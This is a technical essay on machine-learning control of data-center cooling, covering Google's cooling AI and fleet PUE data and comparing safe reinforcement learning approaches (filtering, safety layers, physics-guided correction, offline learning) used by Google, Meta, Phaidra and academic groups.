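The approach stayed in use after 2018, according to Google's 2025 podcast *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*. Pellerzi, an engineer who works on data center construction, says Google has used machine learning to run its cooling plants for several years. He recalls savings of 15 to 40 percent, but adds that he isn't the expert on the subject.

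Both numbers in his range appear in the 2016 announcement, which gave the same result as a 40 percent cut in cooling energy and a 15 percent cut in PUE overhead. He may have been recalling that result rather than a new measurement or a range across sites.

Pellerzi also says the system uses weather forecasts, turning down a chiller and speeding up fans and pumps because of the weather expected two hours later. If he is right, the data-center controller looks much further ahead than BCOOLER did, though Gamble and Gao don't mention forecasts.

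*AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) makes Google's case that AI can benefit the environment. Its passage on data center efficiency covers chips, software and overhead energy, but not AI-run cooling. Google may have stopped using AI-run cooling or may consider it too routine to mention, but the omission is weak evidence for either.

### Can fleet PUE settle the question?

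Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives an average PUE of 1.09 for the company's data centers in 2025. Google's first quarterly report for 2026 has the same twelve-month figure, 1.09, and 1.08 for the quarter. The twelve-month average has fallen slowly:

| Twelve months to the end of | Average PUE of Google's data centers |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.12 |
| 2017 | 1.11 |
| 2019 | 1.10 |
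| 2024 | 1.09 |
| 2025 | 1.09 |

The average PUE fell by 0.02 between 2016 and 2019, which seems consistent with the claimed savings. If cooling made up 37.5 percent of overhead at every data center, as it did at the 2016 test site, cutting cooling energy by 30 percent everywhere would lower a PUE of 1.12 by about 0.014.

But other improvements could have produced the same decline. The twelve-month average PUE reached 1.11 at the end of 2017, when direct control had been running for only a few months and could have had little effect on it. Google also counts transformers, water treatment, offices and staff cafeterias as overhead, so changes there affect PUE.

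The effect of AI control could equally be too small to show in Google's average power usage effectiveness (PUE), which the company rounds to the nearest 0.01. Gamble and Gao wrote only of "multiple" data centers. If those sites used a quarter of Google's data center electricity, a 30 percent cut in their cooling energy would lower the average by about 0.003.

The set of buildings included in the average has also changed. S&P Global (2026) reports that Google's data centers used 42 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 38.4 percent more than in 2024 and more than twice as much as in 2022. New buildings can start with better equipment, which lowers the average even if nothing changes at the older sites.

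If every data center had quickly achieved the 40 percent saving announced in 2016, the twelve-month average would have dropped by about 0.018, too much to be lost in rounding. The average was still 1.12 in the third quarter of 2017, over a year after the announcement, so either most sites had not yet achieved that saving or something else offset it.

Figures for individual sites would be more useful, and Google publishes them. In Singapore, for example, the twelve-month PUE fell from 1.19 in early 2017 to 1.13 at the end of 2021, cutting overhead by about a third. But Google hasn't said whether AI controlled the cooling there. If Google listed the sites and the dates when each controller took over, outside researchers could compare data centers with and without AI control.

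## Other ways of keeping learned cooling controllers within limits

BCOOLER generates thousands of candidate actions and discards those it predicts will break a limit. Other learned cooling controllers either correct a single proposed action or learn the limits in training and run without a separate filter. They are hard to compare because few have run on real equipment. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* finds that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the algorithms.

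### Predictive control on a Google server floor

In work published in 2018, Lazic and colleagues tested a predictive controller in a large Google data center. It controlled dozens of air handling units, not the chiller plant. These units blow air over coils of chilled water and into the cold aisles, where the servers draw it in. Every 30 seconds, the controller set each unit's fan speed and water valve to regulate the temperature in the cold aisles and the pressure difference that pushes cool air through the servers.

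The controller learned a linear model of the server floor from three hours of random changes. Each fan speed or valve setting *u* followed this rule:

$$u_{t+1} = \max\big(u_{\min},\; \min(u_{\max},\; u_t + v_t)\big), \qquad v_t \sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta,\, \Delta)$$

Δ limited each change because abrupt changes can wear out the hardware, and *u*<sub>min</sub> and *u*<sub>max</sub> limited the setting itself. If a fan may run at 40 to 80 percent and is now at 78, a random change of +4 takes it only to 80. The range came from past operation, but Lazic and colleagues suggest that a site without past records could start with a narrow range and widen it gradually.

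These bounds apply to the commands, so they limit the temperature only indirectly. If every fan drifted to its minimum speed at the same time, the aisles might still get too warm. That was unlikely because the settings of the dozens of units changed independently.

After exploration, the controller chose new commands at every step by minimizing a cost over the next *L* steps:

$$\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+L}\sum_i\left[\sum_s q_s\big(x^s_{i,\tau}-x^s_{\text{target}}\big)^2+\sum_c r_c\big(u^c_{i,\tau}-u^c_{\min}\big)^2\right]$$

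Here *x* is a predicted temperature or pressure near unit *i*, *u* is a fan or valve command, and *q* and *r* are weights. The ranges and the limit on each change still applied, and the software calculated each command with a formula that kept it within them.

The temperature and pressure had targets instead of limits. The squared error treats air that is 0.5°C too cold the same as air that is 0.5°C too warm, and the second term rewards slower fans, so the controller tends to settle slightly on the warm side. In a simplified steady state with one fan, where each unit of fan speed cools the aisle by *k* degrees, the cost is lowest when

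$$x - x_{\text{target}} = \frac{r\,(u-u_{\min})}{q\,k}$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever the fan runs above its minimum, so the target has to be somewhat below the servers' temperature limit.

With the model trained on random changes, the temperature was within 0.25°C of its target, and the pressure similarly close, in about 86 percent of the data. The rest includes deviations in both directions, so this figure doesn't show how often the aisles were too warm. Lazic and colleagues compared roughly a day under the new controller with a week under the old ones, and estimated that the new controller cut the cost of cooling the server floor by about 9 percent. The old controllers were cheaper when the server load was low and the incoming water was cold.

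### Ranked penalties for a campus chiller plant

A policy network, which outputs an action without searching, usually learns its limits from penalties in the reward. BCOOLER's team avoided penalties because nobody could say how much energy a violation was worth. Musgrave and colleagues trained a controller for four chillers serving nine buildings at an Australian university. They partly avoided this problem by ranking the most important constraints instead of assigning each an energy value.

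At each step, the reward depends on the highest-ranked constraint that the controller is violating. The hard constraints are that the chillers' output must match the demand for cooling and that the returning water must be between 6.56 and 14°C. Power use affects the reward only when the controller meets both. If the water returns at 15°C, for instance, cutting power use by 100 kW does not increase the reward. A manager can therefore rank the limits without converting them into kilowatt-hours. The softer constraints, such as avoiding frequent switching, still need weights.

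The ranking is used only during training. After training, the network outputs a water flow for each chiller, and the published design does not check these flows against the limits. In the evaluation, the controller saved energy but ran chillers below their minimum of 20 percent of capacity more often than the existing rules did. These periods were short and occurred when the campus needed less than 300 kW of cooling.

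Three of the chillers are rated at 1,700 kW each, so a 300 kW load is less than 18 percent of one chiller's capacity. The fourth is rated at 710 kW, so a 250 kW load is about 35 percent of its capacity. A filter that applied the 20 percent limit would have rejected the large chillers at either load and left the small one, if it was available.

A controller that learns from penalties also has to break limits in order to learn. *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happened in a simulated data center with Singapore's weather, where the server room air had to stay at or below 32°C. The controller made 4,800 decisions, one every 15 minutes for 50 days. With some temperature targets, it broke the limit more than 1,000 times, sometimes by more than 15°C. This would be unacceptable on live servers,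 so training with penalties needs either a good simulator or something that stops bad actions before they reach the equipment.

### A safety layer that corrects the action

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a safety layer added after the policy network. The layer changes the network's proposed action only as much as needed to keep the predicted readings within their limits.

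The layer uses a model that is linear in the action. If *c*(*s*) is the current reading and *a* is the action, the predicted next reading is

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a$$

where *g*(*s*) lists how strongly each part of the action affects the reading. A small neural network calculates *g* from the plant's current state. If the network proposes the action μ and the limit is *C*, the corrected action is

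$$a^* = \mu - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{c(s) + g(s)^{\top}\mu - C}{g(s)^{\top} g(s)}\right)$$

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit. If the action is within the limit, λ is 0 and the layer does not change it.

Suppose the water supplied by two chillers is at 44.6°F and must stay at or below 45°F. Raising the first chiller's setpoint by 1°F warms the supply by 0.4°F at the next step, and raising the second's by 1°F warms it by 0.2°F. The network outputs increases of 1.5 and 1.0°F, which would take the water to 45.4°F. The excess is 0.4°F and the denominator is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2, so λ is 2. The layer reduces the increases to 0.7 and 0.6°F, which brings the predicted supply temperature to exactly 45°F.

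The corrected action has no margin for error, so the water exceeds 45°F if the model underestimates its temperature at all. Dalal and colleagues therefore set *C* somewhat inside the real limit. BCOOLER's margin for uncertainty has the same purpose, but it grows when the networks' predictions differ.

The formula also assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time. In a chiller plant, cooling the water enough to meet a temperature limit might break a limit on flow or pressure. Dalal and colleagues note that software can instead try every combination of limits that might apply together. BCOOLER's 24 observation constraints give 2,024 combinations of three, which a computer can check quickly. On/off choices are a bigger obstacle because the layer assumes that it can change an action by any small amount, while a plant can only run a whole number of pumps.

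The paper describes removing unsafe actions as the simpler approach for controllers that choose from a fixed list, and BCOOLER essentially does this.

The safety layer is closely linked to DeepMind's cooling work. Two of its designers contributed to that work: Todd Hester is named as an inventor on the data-center patent by Evans and colleagues, and Cosmin Paduraru later co-wrote the BCOOLER paper. Dalal and colleagues also give data center cooling as a use for the method. But the system described in the patent and BCOOLER both discard unsafe actions instead of correcting them, so these links don't show that Google's cooling controller ever used the layer.

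Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer in four simulated tasks, none involving a cooling plant. In each task, a controller had to move a ball or a spaceship to a target without hitting the boundaries. The researchers first trained the safety model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. The controller with the safety layer then broke no limits in any of the ten training runs per task. Controllers with penalties often broke limits with each of the six penalty zones the researchers tried.

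In these tests, repeating a single random action throughout each training episode made the model's predictions more accurate but the safety layer less effective. To correct an action, the safety layer needs an estimate of how the reading responds to a change in that action, and the model learns this better from varied actions. BCOOLER had a similar problem with models that predicted accurately without accounting for the effect of actions.

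### Correction with a physical law

Wang and colleagues, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, object that a linear model is a poor fit for the air in a server room. They use the same idea of a minimal correction in a system called Safari, but predict the temperature with an energy balance. Once the room has settled,

$$T_{\text{room}} = T_{\text{supply}} + \frac{\rho\, P}{\alpha f}$$

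where *P* is the power the servers use, *f* is the airflow, ρ is the density of air and α is a constant that the software fits to the room's records.

The airflow is in the denominator, so each reduction warms the room more than the last. Suppose the supply air is at 18°C, the servers use 100 kW and an airflow of 10 kg per second gives a room temperature of 28°C. The constants then work out so that the temperature is 18 + 100/*f*. A straight line fitted at the current airflow rises by 1°C for each kg per second removed:

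| Airflow | Temperature from the straight line | Temperature from the energy balance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg/s | 28°C | 28°C |
| 8 kg/s | 30°C | 30.5°C |
| 6 kg/s | 32°C | 34.7°C |

With a limit of 32°C, a correction based on the straight line would allow a flow of 6 kg per second and leave the room almost 3°C too warm. The energy balance requires at least 7.1 kg per second. The straight line is much more accurate for small changes, so limiting how far each command may move would reduce the problem for Dalal and colleagues' method too.

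Fitting a physical law also takes less data than training a neural network. Safari can fit the law's constants to records from an ordinary controller that never let the room overheat, and then predict what would happen at higher temperatures. Wang and colleagues found that a neural network needed examples of unsafe operation to make these predictions. They also first trained Safari's policy network to imitate the old controller, so it made fewer bad proposals from the beginning.

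In simulation, Safari used 18 to 26.6 percent less total power than conventional control and broke the limit 94.5 to 99 percent less often than a controller trained with penalties, which would still leave 10 to 55 violations for every 1,000 by that controller. An earlier version of the work, *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, assumes that the air in the room is well mixed, so its prediction would not show a hot spot behind one rack. Wang and colleagues later added a model of how the temperature varies around the room. A chiller plant would need many more equations, since its temperatures depend on several machines with different operating modes.

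### Learning from records in a working data center

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed recent field test, at a commercial data center in China. The researchers trained a policy network only on past records, 20 months from one server room and 15 months from another, without a simulator or trial and error on the equipment. As on Google's server floor, the controller set fan speeds and water valves, with up to 22 values per room.

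The temperature limit enters the reward through a smooth penalty for each sensor in the cold aisles:

$$\beta\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,T-T_{\text{limit}}}\big)$$

Leaving out the weight β, the penalty is about 0.13 when the air is 2°C below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 when it is 2°C above. The controller therefore has a reason to cool the air before it reaches the limit. In training, the policy network π maximizes

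$$\lambda\, Q(s, \pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2 - \ell$$

where *Q* is the estimated long-term reward and *a* is the action in the records. The squared term keeps the network close to what the old controllers did, which avoids actions whose effects are poorly known. The last term, ℓ, favors actions for which a model that predicts forward in time agrees with one that predicts backward.

Once trained, the network ran on a server inside the data center. The software averaged each output with the previous four, then sent the result directly to the air units as a command. If the network's output for fan speed jumped from 50 to 80 percent, the fan would go to 56 percent at once and reach 80 percent 20 minutes later. Averaging prevents erratic commands but delays the response to a sudden rise in heat.

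As a simple safeguard, the operator at first let the network control only four of the 10 or 11 air units in each room and left the others under their usual controllers. After the earlier tests went well, it let the network control six units and then all of them. If the network had failed in the early tests, most of the cooling would still have worked normally.

The tests ran for about 2,000 hours in 2024. Zhan and colleagues report no temperature violations, and the air units used 14 to 21 percent less energy per unit of server energy. These savings exclude the chiller plant. In one room, the air units' power fell from about 24 to 20 kW while the servers used around 550 kW, so the saving was less than 1 percent of the servers' power. The two controllers being compared also ran on different days.

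The study offers some evidence that penalty weights are not always hard to set. Zhan and colleagues scaled each weight automatically from the average size of its term in the records. They also tried making the temperature penalty five and ten times larger on a small test system with 22 servers and one air unit. Every version stayed within the limit, and energy efficiency changed little. But each test lasted only six hours, and a single air unit is much simpler than BCOOLER's plants with their 24 observation constraints. Two other learned controllers saved energy on the same test system but often let the air get too warm.

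### Meta's airflow controller

*Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes how Meta trained its controller in a simulator. Fans cool the data centers by blowing outside air over the servers. The simulator uses physical equations for the building, its equipment and the weather. Starting from recorded conditions, the software tries different airflows in the simulator, keeps the actions with the best results and trains a policy network to reproduce them. The simulator can also produce conditions missing from the records, such as an unusual heat wave.

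Since a pilot that began in 2021, Meta's learned controller has directly controlled only the supply airflow setpoint. The building management system remained responsible for keeping temperature between 65 and 85°F and humidity between 13 and 80 percent. This division limits the damage from a bad action, although too little airflow can still overheat servers. Meta says that in simulation it wants either the cold-aisle temperature to stay within a set rise or the pressure to keep hot air from flowing back. It doesn't describe a separate check on each command in live operation.

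The pilot used 20 percent less fan energy and 4 percent less water on average, and Meta reports that temperatures never left their permitted range. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of fan speed, so a 20 percent saving requires only about 7 percent less airflow than normal. Such a modest change makes the reported temperature record more plausible.

Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) says the company has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centers. Most of its newest data centers for AI use liquid cooling instead. Meta planned in 2024 to apply the method to its new designs, but the 2026 article doesn't say that it has.

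### Phaidra and Trane

Phaidra, Gao's company, sells learned controllers for liquid-cooled data centers. When many AI chips start a job together, their power use can jump within seconds. According to Phaidra (2026), an ordinary controller responds only after the coolant warms up, which is three to five minutes late. Phaidra's agent monitors the power use of the server racks and sends new setpoints to the coolant distribution units, which pump liquid to the servers, before the heat reaches the coolant sensors.

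The company reports that this reduced temperature overshoots by 75 to 80 percent in live tests against well-tuned PID controllers. It doesn't explain in its announcement how the agent enforces limits or what happens when the agent fails. It recommends using the steadier temperatures to run warmer water and save energy, which makes the backup more important. Suppose a sudden load makes the coolant overshoot by 4°C under the old controller and 1°C under the agent. An operator who raises the normal temperature by 3°C keeps the old peak. But if the agent fails and the old controller takes over, the same load will push the peak 3°C above what the plant was designed for, unless the backup also lowers the normal temperature.

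Salivio (2026), in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*, reports that Aligned, a data center company, is installing Phaidra's Prism across its sites as a read-only assistant. Prism reads sensor data and documents, looks for early signs of faults and answers operators' questions. Because it can't send commands, its mistakes affect the cooling only if a person acts on them, as with Google's 2016 recommendations.

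It is unclear whether the AI optimization that Trane now offers with its plant-control software descends from BCOOLER.

### The case for and against filtering

The guarantees in this table assume that the software works as designed:

| Controller | What has limits or targets | When they act | What is guaranteed | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOOLER, filtering | Commands and 24 kinds of future readings | Before each command | Commands stay in bounds; readings do if the predictions are correct | Two commercial sites |
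| Google server floor, predictive control | Fan and valve commands; targets for temperature and pressure | At each 30-second step | Commands stay in bounds | One data center |
| Safety layer | Readings one step ahead | After the network proposes an action | Readings stay in bounds if the linear model is correct and only one limit needs a correction | Simulated balls and spaceships |
| Campus chillers, ranked penalties | Cooling supplied, water temperature and other readings | During training | Nothing | Apparently only fitted models and past data |
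| Safari, physics-guided correction | Air temperature | After the network proposes an action | Temperature stays in bounds if the physical model is correct | Simulated data centers |
| Chinese data center, offline learning | Air temperatures | During training | Nothing | Two server rooms |
| Meta, simulator training | Aisle temperature or pressure | During training, as far as published | Nothing published | A pilot region, then other air-cooled data centers |
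| Phaidra's coolant agent | Not published | Not published | Nothing published | Live data centers, according to Phaidra |

Filtering suits a chiller plant because it can handle on/off choices and complicated rules about which machines may run together. It also makes limits easy to change, whereas a network that learned a limit from penalties would normally need retraining.

However, search becomes impractical with many settings. Trying four values for each of the 22 settings in the Chinese server room would produce about 18 trillion combinations. Pruning would help less there than at BCOOLER's sites, because fewer rules tie the fans and valves together. Predictive control and policy networks are better suited to such a room.

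A filter can also leave the controller with no action to take. A policy network always produces an action, and a safety layer could be designed to choose the one that exceeds a limit by the least. That might be better than no action if the water is already slightly too warm, but returning to rule-based control is safer when the cause is unknown.

The field results don't show that filtering keeps readings within limits better than the alternatives do. Zhan and colleagues and Meta report no temperature violations, while BCOOLER broke some of its limits. But BCOOLER had many more limits to meet, some of which were too tight even for the old rules. Zhan and colleagues' controller also kept the cold aisles well below their limit, so a filter would rarely have had anything to reject. BCOOLER sometimes saved energy by running the water right at its limit, where checking every action is much more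 useful.

Operators can combine these methods. A policy network could propose an action for a large server room, and a filter could compare it with a few hundred similar actions and reject any that would break a limit. This would avoid searching trillions of combinations while still checking each command before it reached the equipment. Like BCOOLER, the combined system would need a model whose predictions respond correctly to changes in the action.
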